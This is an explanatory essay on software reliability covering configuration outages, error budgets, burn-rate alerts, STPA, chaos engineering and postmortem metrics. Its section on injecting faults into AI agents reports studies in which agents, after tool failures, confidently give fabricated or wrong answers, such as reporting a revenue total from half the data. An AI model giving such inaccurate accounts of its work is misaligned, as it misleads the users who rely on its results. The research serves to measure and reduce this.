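All three companies had careful procedures for code and much weaker ones for the data that code reads. CrowdStrike and Google had put the defective code through a staged rollout, but the rollout could not reveal the defect until data that triggered it arrived. They exempted the data for speed, yet a canary of about ten minutes would probably have exposed each of the three failures. Google's engineers were responding within two minutes, and an automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem three minutes after customers saw the first errors. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a certain common type of notification.

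### Outages in 2026

Configuration changes continued to cause outages in 2026. On 27 February, a change to the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models disrupted them for nearly two hours, according to the copy of Google's report in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). On 25 July, an incompatible configuration update interrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI products. Engineers rolled the update back within an hour, but a bug in the deployment system kept them from blocking it properly, and an automated deployment reinstalled it about an hour and a half later. OpenAI (2026) has since fixed the bug and is extending how long it monitors a configuration change before the change reaches all users.

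Work to make rollouts safer can itself cause failures. On 20 February, an automated task at Cloudflare withdrew internet addresses belonging to its customers. Cloudflare had written the task to replace a risky manual procedure, as part of the same programme that produced Snapstone (Cloudflare, 2026). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) makes this point and judges the outage smaller than Cloudflare's earlier ones.

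Large outages also have causes other than bad configuration. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Microsoft's outage of 12 November, which disrupted Outlook and Teams, came from a software change that it had begun to roll out in July. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, until traffic rose while server capacity was reduced. More than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway then stopped responding. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the defect was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, and that Microsoft had tested mainly on less powerful ones. No practical waiting period would have been long enough to reveal the defect, but a test on the newer machines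 under heavy load might have found it.

Staging every configuration change also takes a lot of engineering work, and its benefits are hard to see when it succeeds. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for programmers, argues that the largest systems will probably need it but that it slows development too much to be worth it for smaller companies. The gym firm has a few dozen customers and can distribute a patch in one night, so it could reasonably settle for trying each change on its own computers and then at one friendly gym.

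## How much failure should a service allow itself?

Releasing changes often usually causes more failures than releasing them rarely, but users get new features and repairs sooner. Programmers tend to push for faster releases, and the engineers who keep the service running tend to resist. Google manages this conflict by deciding in advance how much failure to allow each service. In the feedback loop, this limit helps engineers detect when a service is failing too much, and it restricts how quickly the company puts new code into use.

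### From an objective to a budget

A service level indicator is a measurement of how well a service is working, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective is a target for that measurement, for example 99.9% over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits:

error budget = (1 − objective) × period,

or, for a service that counts requests, (1 − objective) × number of requests. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% objective allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. Google usually counts requests, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working.

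| Objective | Outage allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its first book on reliability engineering, explains why the company does not aim for 100% reliability. Each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. In one example, a service earns $1 million, and raising its target from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its products for businesses because YouTube was still changing quickly.

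### When the budget runs out

Programmers may keep releasing changes until they use up the budget. Releases then stop until the service is meeting its objective again. This gives programmers their own reason to test more carefully as the budget shrinks, but it works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such rules for an imaginary game that gets new server code every day. If the game has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and the highest-priority repairs. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem. Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so a freeze should remove the main source of new failures, though it also delays less urgent repairs.

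The rule is hardest to follow after a large outage. Cloudflare's main disruption in November 2025 lasted about three hours. If every request to a service failed for that long, the outage would use up more than four months of a 99.9% budget. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that even a one-month freeze may be unacceptable, and advises teams to at least slow their releases drastically.

### Burn-rate alerts

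A team that checks its budget once a month will learn of a problem too late. An alert that goes off whenever errors exceed 0.1% for ten minutes has the opposite fault, since it could go off 144 times a day while the service still met a 99.9% objective. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast the service is using its budget:

burn rate = error rate / (1 − objective).

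At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly as long as the period. At 14.4, an hour of failures uses

14.4 × 1 hour / 720 hours = 2%

of a 30-day budget, and the whole budget would last only 50 hours. For a 99.9% objective, that means 1.44% of requests are failing. Google suggests calling an engineer, at any time of day, when the average over the past hour passes this level. After a period without errors, a total outage triggers the alert in under a minute, while a 5% error rate takes about 17 minutes. The rate over the past five minutes must also be above 14.4, so that the alert stops soon after the failure does.

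A second alert calls an engineer if the service uses 5% of its budget in six hours. Slower losses, such as 10% in three days, can wait for the next working day.

This method suits services with a lot of traffic and moderately strict objectives. If a service with a 99.9% objective receives ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of its monthly budget and produces a burn rate of 100 for that hour (Google's text gives 1,000, apparently by mistake). Engineers can add artificial requests to steady the measurement, but if those succeed while real ones fail, they hide the problem. At 99.999%, a total outage uses the month's budget in 26 seconds, probably before anyone has read the alert. If a staged rollout limits a bad change to 1% of users, the same budget lasts 43 minutes.

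### Why Google took Chubby down on purpose

A service can also be too reliable for its users' good. Chubby is a Google service that lets programs on different machines coordinate, for example by giving only one of them permission to change a file. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public noticed.

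Google's engineers responded by making sure that Chubby met its objective without greatly exceeding it. If no real failure had brought availability below the target in a given quarter, they took Chubby down themselves. Teams that depended on it too heavily found out fairly soon and had to change their services. Google's *Service Level Objectives* makes the general point that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the company has promised. These planned outages differ in purpose from fault injection, in which engineers cause failures to see how a system responds.

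Chubby's users were other engineering teams at the same company, who could redesign their programs. A deliberate outage would be harder to justify to paying customers.

### What the numbers can hide

Suppose the gym software firm moves its program to the web and signs up 1,000 gyms, each of which sends the same number of requests. If every request from one gym fails for a month while all other requests succeed, the overall success rate is 99.9%. The firm has met its objective, even though one gym could not sign up any members that month.

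Average response times have a similar weakness. In Google's example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% take 20 times as long. An alert based on the average would miss large changes among those slow requests. Google therefore prefers objectives such as "99% of requests finish within 100 milliseconds", which limit how many requests can be slow.

Counting requests also gives heavy users more weight. In Google's office products, the most active users are about 1,000 times as active as the least active, so the success rate mostly reflects the experience of the most active users. In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues propose measuring how much of each user's time the service was working. They calculate this over periods of many lengths, which distinguishes one long outage from many short ones. Their measure would reduce the bias towards heavy users, but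 the gym with no service would still be only one in 1,000. To find it, the firm would have to look at each gym's results separately.

Teams can also meet an objective without improving the service. Google allows a team that is having trouble launching features to loosen its objective. This is reasonable if users don't mind the lower reliability, but the team has an incentive to do it even if they do. A team can also classify errors so that they don't count. Thurgood's policy requires work on reliability if misclassified errors have concealed a missed objective. It is unclear how often teams abuse these options.

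A more basic objection is that small failures may reveal little about large ones. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein compares error budgets to a theory from industrial safety in *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (Surfing Complexity, 2021). Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, reported in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. He concluded that preventing the small accidents would prevent the large ones. Hochstein thinks error budgets depend on the same assumption because they mainly give information about minor incidents. Near misses use none of the budget, and a major incident uses all of it at once.

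Later research contradicted Heinrich. One study found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths, and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had gone six years without an injury before it exploded in 2010. These comparisons are suggestive at best for software, and the airline result could arise if safer airlines report incidents more carefully. But two of the earlier outages fit Hochstein's argument. CrowdStrike's defective code ran for months, and Google's for two weeks, before it received data that made it fail. Until then, neither defect would have used any error budget.

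Hochstein also doubts that a team needs a budget if its programmers run their own code and can choose to work on reliability, since they already know which problems keep waking them up. That seems right for recurring problems. A budget is more useful where one group writes the code and another handles the failures.

### Google's turn to hazard analysis

Google now considers error budgets insufficient for some of its products. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, write that budgets worked well for web services that stored little data. But they say the company now has "error budgets of zero" for some losses, including privacy breaches and lost data, which it has to prevent altogether. They also point out that learning from past failures requires having some, and Google works hard to have few. Their criticism carries some weight because Treynor Sloss started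 the team that made error budgets popular.

Google turned to STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of accidents that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Under this model, an accident can happen even if every component works as designed, because the components together fail to keep the system in a safe state. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems in advance, on paper. Engineers go through four steps:

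1. They name the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses under bad conditions.
2. They draw which parts of the system control which others, and what information each part gets back.
3. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
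4. They work out how each dangerous action could come about, for example through a bad decision or false information.

A 2021 outage at Google shows what they are looking for. A Google program reduces a service's share of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its allowance. The program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, calculated correctly from it, and scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage. The system was in a hazardous state throughout the delay, but the cut had not yet caused any failures that would count against an error budget.

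Google has also used STPA before writing any code. Engineers on Google Maps had designed a program to add road closures to the map by comparing the latest file of closures with the previous one and adding whatever was new. If a closure first appeared in the second file and the program failed to add it, the program would never try again, because the closure would also be in the third file and would no longer count as new. Drivers could then get directions down a street closed for a parade. The engineers found three such flaws in an hour and a half, and seven after about 27 hours in total, according to *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's engineering podcast. The 27 hours included the repairs, which only meant rewriting the design document. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) estimates that fixing the flaws after launch would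 have taken months.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems, each taking a few engineer-weeks, found hundreds of ways losses could occur. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) report in *STPA for Software Workshop* that by March 2026 Google had applied STPA and a related method for past incidents to dozens of critical systems. These figures come from people who promote the method at Google, and they count flaws and analyses. The number of outages prevented is much harder to determine, since some of the flaws might never have caused one. Google was already analysing its cloud systems in 2024 and still had a large outage in June 2025, though that may only mean that nobody had yet examined the part that failed.

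A little evidence comes from outside the company. The blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to the system behind an outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database and concluded that the method would have revealed the problems beforehand. But the analysis came after the outage, when it was easier to know which questions mattered.

STPA is also hard to spread. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and that most people who attended workshops did not go on to analyse their own systems.

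Even "zero" involves some compromise. Google's engineers usually stop about 20% of the way through a full analysis, because by then they have found enough flaws to fix. They decide which to fix first partly by cost. They avoid ranking flaws by probability because they rarely have enough data to estimate it. Littlewood and Strigini described the same difficulty for aircraft software.

### Which harms can have a budget?

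A budget makes most sense for failures that are common enough to measure and easy to fix. If a web page does not load, the user can try again. Google contrasts an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user another person's private contacts. Engineers can fix the missing pictures while the service keeps running, but if private contacts are exposed, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down until they have found the cause. Google also says that the last fraction of a percent of reliability is not worth pursuing, with exceptions such as pacemakers and antilock brakes.

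A percentage can also make serious harm look small. If a service handles ten million requests a day, a target of at most one privacy breach per million requests would permit ten breaches a day. If the service grows tenfold, the same target permits 100. For harms of this kind, the company should at least track the number of people affected and investigate every case. With an objective of zero, the company decides in advance that a single breach is enough to stop releases. This does not make the true rate zero, and no run of requests without a breach can prove that it is. Stopping releases after a breach may also be too late if the harm is irreversible.

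Makers of AI models can use error budgets for outages and slow responses much as other companies do. Budgets for the content of answers are harder to set, because someone has to decide which answers count as failures. Google's chapter on objectives recommends tracking whether a service returns the right answer, but adds that this is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility.

Suppose a company wants at most 0.1% of a model's answers to contain a serious error, and uses a second program to check them. The checker catches every serious error but also wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are seriously wrong, which just meets the target, but the checker flags about 1,100. The company would have to review the flagged answers by hand, or measure the checker's error rate very precisely, to know whether it had met the target. It would also need separate limits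 for different kinds of error, since a wrong dose of medicine is more serious than a wrong film date.

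## What can be learned by causing failures on purpose?

Programs contain a lot of code that runs only when something else fails. A program may stop waiting for a response after a set time (a timeout), send the request again (a retry) or use a reasonable substitute (a fallback). For example, Netflix's home screen can show popular titles if the service that makes personal recommendations fails.

Ordinary use runs this recovery code far less often than the rest of the program, so its defects can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a service fails on one request in 10,000. Three million requests then run the fallback only 300 times, and 300 runs without an error support only the claim that the fallback fails less than 1% of the time (by the rule of three). With fault injection, engineers can get those runs without waiting for real failures. This covers the first two steps of the feedback loop,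 because they expose the recovery code to use and can detect its failures at a time they choose.

### Errors that programs received and mishandled

The best evidence that recovery code needs this attention comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, in which Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data on many machines. In 48 of them, all or most users lost access or data, although the designers had meant these systems to survive the loss of a component. In 92% of those 48, the program received an explicit error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the less severe failures.

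Many of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the program ignored the error or only logged it. In 8%, it shut down the whole system in response to an error that did not require it. In 2%, a programmer had left a "TODO" comment where the recovery code should have been, and one of these omissions took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, the recovery code was so wrong that a test running each of its lines once would have exposed the defect. Simple tests or code reviews could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. The remaining mishandled errors were harder to foresee. In one case, a computer with faulty memory reported nearly every block of data it read as corrupt, and the storage system marked good data as lost for everyone.

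The tests would not have needed a large system either. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures.

Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches code for the three simplest mistakes. In nine systems it found 121 new defects and 379 doubtful practices, and raised 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 cases reported to them and rejected 17. One empty error handler contained the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its own code.

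The percentages come from only 48 cases, and a sample of failures cannot show how often recovery code works. The new defects are stronger evidence, because the researchers had derived the rules from old failures. The results also give reason to doubt random fault injection. Developers of some of these systems already injected random errors, so the reported failures were probably ones that this testing had missed. About three-quarters of the failures needed more than one event, usually in a particular order, so a random error would rarely occur at the right moment to cause one. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the error handler and writing a test that reaches it.

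### A chaos experiment at Netflix

Testing one program's error handler can miss problems that arise between services, and Netflix could not reproduce its whole system in a laboratory, so it caused failures in the live service. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware) during working hours. Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive these shutdowns, much as Google's planned outages of Chubby led other teams to depend on it less. About once a month, Netflix also redirects its traffic as if a whole Amazon data-centre region had failed.

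Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned these exercises into a general method, in which each one is an experiment with a hypothesis and a control group. Netflix later automated it, as Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) describe in *Automating chaos experiments in production*. Their example is the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching:

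1. The engineers define normal behaviour by how many people successfully start a video each second, a number that follows a regular daily pattern.
2. They state a hypothesis: if bookmarks fail, people can still start videos, though perhaps from the beginning.
3. The platform randomly assigns 1% of users to a treated group and 1% to a control group. Each group gets its own small copy of the servers that call the bookmarks service. For the treated group, every call to that service returns an error.
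4. The platform compares the two groups' video starts, errors and server measurements.
5. It ends the experiment early if the treated users are having too much trouble.

Netflix runs these experiments as canary releases in which the change is a fault, and analyses the results with the same software it uses for other canaries. Because the engineers' usual measurements were about five minutes old, a separate program counts video starts every second so that an experiment can be stopped quickly. Experiments run only on weekdays from nine to five, and together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region.

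The platform found several incorrect timeouts, and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. In one experiment, it delayed a service's responses by about 900 milliseconds. With that delay, a program that can wait for only ten responses at once, the default at Netflix, can make about 11 calls a second and rejects the rest. The fix was to shorten the timeout.

Another experiment gave false reassurance. Netflix made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. But in a later incident, none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a kind of failure the experiment had not imitated. In 2017, Basiri and colleagues listed malformed configuration values among the conditions worth testing, though Netflix had concentrated on hardware and software failures. The blank fields behind Google Cloud's June 2025 outage were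 such values, but engineers can test only for the ones they think of. An experiment on 1% of users is also unlikely to set off a self-sustaining overload, because most of the system is not under strain.

Few teams at Netflix used the platform regularly, so its makers began to generate experiments automatically. To protect viewers, they ran only experiments the system seemed likely to survive, so they excluded services without a fallback. Listing every service's timeouts and fallbacks on one page revealed some inconsistent settings without any experiment.

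It is hard to tell how many outages all this prevented. The account comes from Netflix employees, who did not publish outage rates from before and after or compare teams that used the platform with teams that did not. Much of the other evidence also comes from practitioners, and *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, covers their writing as well as academic papers. Practitioners disagree about experimenting on live systems. Some consider it too risky, while others think a test system behaves too differently to be informative. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how companies use the method in developing and releasing software, favours live experiments if engineers can control the fault. That rule is reasonable for a streaming company, where the worst result is an interrupted film, but a hospital would need to be much surer that it could control the fault.

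### Working backwards from success

Testing combinations of faults is harder, because n parts that can each work or fail have 2ⁿ combinations. When someone opens the Netflix app, the request that loads the first list of videos has roughly 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Engineers can choose combinations at random or rely on experts' hunches, but random choice wastes most of the experiments, and relying on hunches requires a different expert for each service.

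Peter Alvaro and two colleagues proposed lineage-driven fault injection in 2015. It starts from a request that succeeded, traces which services contributed, and asks which faults could have prevented the success. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted it to Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*. In their main example, the app first got its list of videos from a cache, a store of ready-made results. The software made the cache fail, and the request still succeeded, because the app compiled the list from other services instead. In simplified form, call the cache C and the other services M, G and P. The request succeeds if

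C or (M and G and P)

work. It therefore fails only if C fails together with at least one of M, G and P. The software no longer needs to test C alone, or any combination in which C works. That leaves three pairs to try: C with M, C with G, and C with P. Each experiment either finds a defect or reveals another route to success, which rules out more combinations.

The software covered the app's opening request in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could have stopped people from watching. Several involved more than one fault.

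The coverage was approximate in two ways. Netflix could not replay a request exactly, so the software used other users' requests that it predicted would call the same services. It also treated each service as either working or failed, so the search left out cases where a service returned a wrong answer. Alvaro and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they did not compare them with a random search on the same request. In earlier tests on standard protocols, the method had needed far fewer runs than injecting failures at random.

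### Injecting faults into AI agents

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as databases and websites. If a tool fails, the model often decides whether to retry, use another tool or report the problem. A program like Aspirator can't inspect that decision because it isn't written in an error handler, so researchers inject faults to see what the agent does. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) describes itself as the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate such agents, and many similar studies followed within the year.

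Agents respond much better to error messages than to bad data. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Telling the agents to check each result did not help. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly and 48% of those in which it returned poor data.

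Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined what agents told the user after a tool failed. Across 2,100 runs with four models, the agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and confidently gave a wrong answer in 6% to 26%. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents admitted failure or gave no result in 78% of runs. These agents mostly went wrong when they received no error, unlike the programs that Yuan and colleagues studied, which mishandled errors they did receive.

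Correct recoveries rose from 46% to 56%, and fabricated answers fell from 17% to 11%, after the addition of a second, stronger model and code that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output. An earlier version, which only asked the second model whether an answer was invented, rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

A control group matters even more for agents than at Netflix, because agents vary so much from run to run. In Kraishan's study, two runs of the same task without a fault ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery.

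Injected faults may also reflect what researchers imagine more than what happens in real use. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* by drawing their mix of faults from 57,240 online discussions of agents' tools. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of two related models tolerated faults no better than the smaller. But people seldom report faults that go away by themselves, so 91% of the mix was permanent, making the test harsher than ordinary use.

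Newer models can do much better. In later experiments in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case in which recovery was possible. The prompt supplied the exact text to write, so these tests measured little beyond whether the agents carried out the steps. Gupta also found that advice on recovery can do harm. It cut the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, from 66% to 57%. In all 20 cases that failed because of the advice, a service had returned a request to wait one or five seconds, and the agent reported the task as incomplete and stopped. This may be because the advice included an instruction to report incomplete work if a step remained blocked. An earlier test with GPT-6.1 Sol showed a similar loss.

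An agent that retries an action may perform it twice, because the first attempt may have succeeded without the agent receiving confirmation. Xu (2026) tested this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by interrupting and repeating such actions. Simple set-ups performed the action twice in 117 of 200 cases, while a system with full safeguards never did. Its safeguards included a label for each action, so that the receiving system could ignore a second copy, and a check after a crash on whether the action had happened. Without that check, the system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where it crashed after an action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. The full system handled actions at about a seventh of the rate of the simplest one. Xu replayed recorded model responses, so the benefit came entirely from conventional software around the model.

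Agents that work in teams can also lose information when they pass it to one another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted messages in more than 29,000 runs. About 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign, and the share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. With these faults, teams with a flat layout completed 53% of their tasks, against about 3% for teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy, mainly because agents in a flat layout had another way to get the evidence they needed. Changing the layout fixed 19% to 27% of failed cases, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%.

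All of these researchers used benchmarks or test systems. An experiment on real customers' agents would be harder to contain than one on bookmarks, because an agent might respond to the injected fault by making a wrong payment, and stopping the experiment would not reverse the payment.

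## Do postmortems make organisations better at avoiding failure?

Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, but real incidents reveal others. Many software companies write a postmortem after each serious incident, mainly to diagnose what went wrong but also to help decide which repairs to make. A postmortem is blameless if the company does not use it to punish the people involved.

### What goes into a blameless postmortem

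According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a postmortem records the incident, the harm it did, what engineers did to limit that harm, the causes, and the tasks meant to prevent a repeat. Teams decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers at Google include any data loss, a user-visible outage above a set threshold, and a failure that monitoring missed. Senior engineers review the draft to check that the analysis is deep enough and the fixes have the right priority. The team then shares it widely within the company.

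The online marketplace Etsy helped make the practice popular. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, Allspaw (2012) wrote that when a company punishes engineers for mistakes, they stop talking about what they did and saw. Managers then know less about how the work is really done, and conditions that could cause the next failure stay hidden. At Etsy, engineers could describe what they had done, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Some also emailed the whole company about their own mistakes, as *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports.

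Suppose the programmer who wrote the gym firm's renewal code had seen a warning about dates in 2021 and switched it off. If she expects to lose her job over it, she will probably leave it out of the postmortem, and the firm will correct only one line. If she mentions it, a colleague may admit to doing the same because nearly all those warnings were false alarms. The firm can then fix the warnings and look for other date errors they would have caught.

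Google sometimes rewards people who handle a mistake well. In 2014, one of its engineers told a company-wide meeting how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. The audience of thousands, including the company's founders, applauded him, and colleagues had already given him two small bonuses.

### Accountability and root causes

One objection to blameless postmortems is that nobody is held responsible. Google's postmortems assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. This is usually a fair assumption about a coding mistake, but it could hide recklessness or sabotage. It can also protect managers, because a postmortem might record that the team had no test system without mentioning that a director had twice refused to pay for one.

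Allspaw answered that a company should balance safety with accountability. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability", in which the people closest to a failure help prevent the next one instead of being punished. That seems right for honest mistakes. A company still needs a separate procedure for misconduct, but has to keep it narrow, because engineers will again withhold information if they think an ordinary mistake could be treated as misconduct.

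Another objection is to the search for a single root cause. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents in medicine, argued in his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail* that large systems always contain many small faults. Their defences stop most of these doing harm, so a disaster requires several faults to combine. Cook thought naming one of them as the root cause reflected a wish for something simple to blame. He also warned that people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

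The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 fits this description. The sensor supplied one value too few, but the outage also depended on weaknesses in the tests, the checking software and the release process. Correcting any one of these four faults would have prevented the outage or made it much smaller. An investigator who stopped at the missing value would have left the other three in place.

The disagreement is partly about words, since Google tells its engineers to look for both "root cause(s)" and contributing causes. A team also has to choose what to fix first, so an unranked list of twenty causes doesn't help much.

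*Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022) makes the stronger claim that root-cause analysis can make people less likely to admit mistakes. The VOID (Verica Open Incident Database) is a public collection of incident reports that Nash ran at Verica, a chaos engineering company. The claim is plausible where investigations usually name a person as the cause, but public reports are weak evidence of what employees kept to themselves.

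### Why average recovery time is a poor measure

To find out whether postmortems help, a company needs a measure of improvement. A common choice is mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average length of an incident. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Davidovič tested whether MTTR can reveal a real improvement. He took incident records from three unnamed companies, randomly split each company's incidents into two groups, and shortened every incident in one group by 10%. He then compared the two groups' averages, and repeated the process many times. The table combines his results, as quoted in FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, with the incident counts from Nash's slides.

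| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Simulations in which MTTR got worse | Simulations in which MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

The improvement was real in every simulation, but for two of the companies, about two in five simulations appeared to show things getting worse.

This happens because incidents vary so much in length. More than half of those in the VOID ended within two hours, according to InfoQ, a news site for programmers, but a few lasted for days and pulled the average up. Suppose that a company has 50 incidents a year, and that their durations have a standard deviation of 1.5 times the mean, m. The standard error of one year's average is then

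1.5m/√50 ≈ 0.21m,

and the standard error of the difference between two years' averages is

√2 × 0.21m ≈ 0.30m.

A real improvement of 10% is only a third of this, so the second year would look worse more than a third of the time. For the improvement to equal two standard errors, the company would need n incidents in each period, where

1.5 × √(2/n) = 0.05,

so n = 1,800. That is 36 years of incidents before the change and 36 years after it, and even then the company would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result.

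In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) repeated Davidovič's experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. MTTR increased about a third of the time, even though the incidents in one group had become shorter. Nash concluded that companies should stop using MTTR.

Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, agrees about MTTR but thinks it would be a mistake to stop measuring duration. He replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long incidents, and simulated a company with 100 incidents a year. Comparing one year with the next detected a 10% improvement less than a tenth of the time and a 50% improvement 97% of the time. Detecting the smaller improvement reliably took about 4,000 incidents in each of the two groups, which one company would need 80 years to collect and 80 companies could collect in a year. Duration may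 therefore be useful for noticing very large changes or for comparing many organisations, if they record incidents in the same way.

That condition is hard to meet. Someone has to decide when an incident began and ended, and companies do this differently. The video company Wistia once had a 116-hour incident, but the company was only updating some logs and was not very worried. Across about 7,000 incidents, Nash found no meaningful link between an incident's length and how severe the company considered it.

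MTTR can also get worse because a company has prevented some failures. Suppose it has 40 incidents of 30 minutes and ten of five hours in one year, an average of 84 minutes. If its postmortems then help it prevent half of the short incidents, the average rises to 120 minutes, even though the total time lost falls from 70 hours to 60.

MTTR is still common. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, part of the software company's handbook, describes a dashboard that tracks it. Clint Byrum said on Google's reliability podcast that MTTR had come back even after Davidovič discredited it.

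### Why counting incidents can mislead

An incident count isn't skewed by very long incidents, but it also varies by chance. If incidents occur independently at an average of 50 a year, one year's count has a standard deviation of about seven, and the difference between two years' counts has a standard deviation of ten. A fall from 50 to 40 could therefore easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the count depends on people's willingness to report. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year and employees report 30% of them. It introduces blameless postmortems, and the next year there are 80 incidents, of which employees report 60%. The official count rises from 30 to 48, although the true number has fallen by a fifth.

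Amy Edmondson found something similar in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared medication errors in eight units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer, but they had higher rates of detected errors. A researcher who did not know the error rates then studied the units and found that staff in those with high rates talked about mistakes more openly, while staff in some of the others feared punishment. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors, not making more. The sample was small and the study could not measure undetected errors, but it shows why a manager should not assume that the unit with the fewest reports is the safest.

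If managers reward low incident counts, employees also have a reason not to declare incidents. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that both raw counts and MTTR create perverse incentives.

Data that does not depend on people's willingness to report problems, such as the number of failed requests, is a better starting point. It is still noisy, because one large outage can cause more failed requests than the rest of the year combined. GitLab also aims for its own alerts to detect more than 80% of serious incidents before the first customer reports them. That share measures detection fairly directly, but not whether the company has learned to prevent incidents.

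### Do organisations learn from their failures?

Google writes in a chapter called *Postmortem Culture* that it "weathers fewer outages" because of its postmortem culture, but the chapter gives no figures and no comparison with teams that work differently. In a later chapter with the same title, Google bases this belief on its experience. Nash has "a pretty deep suspicion" that companies that study their incidents closely will outperform others. These are informed opinions, but they come from people who promote the practice and whose companies had already adopted it.

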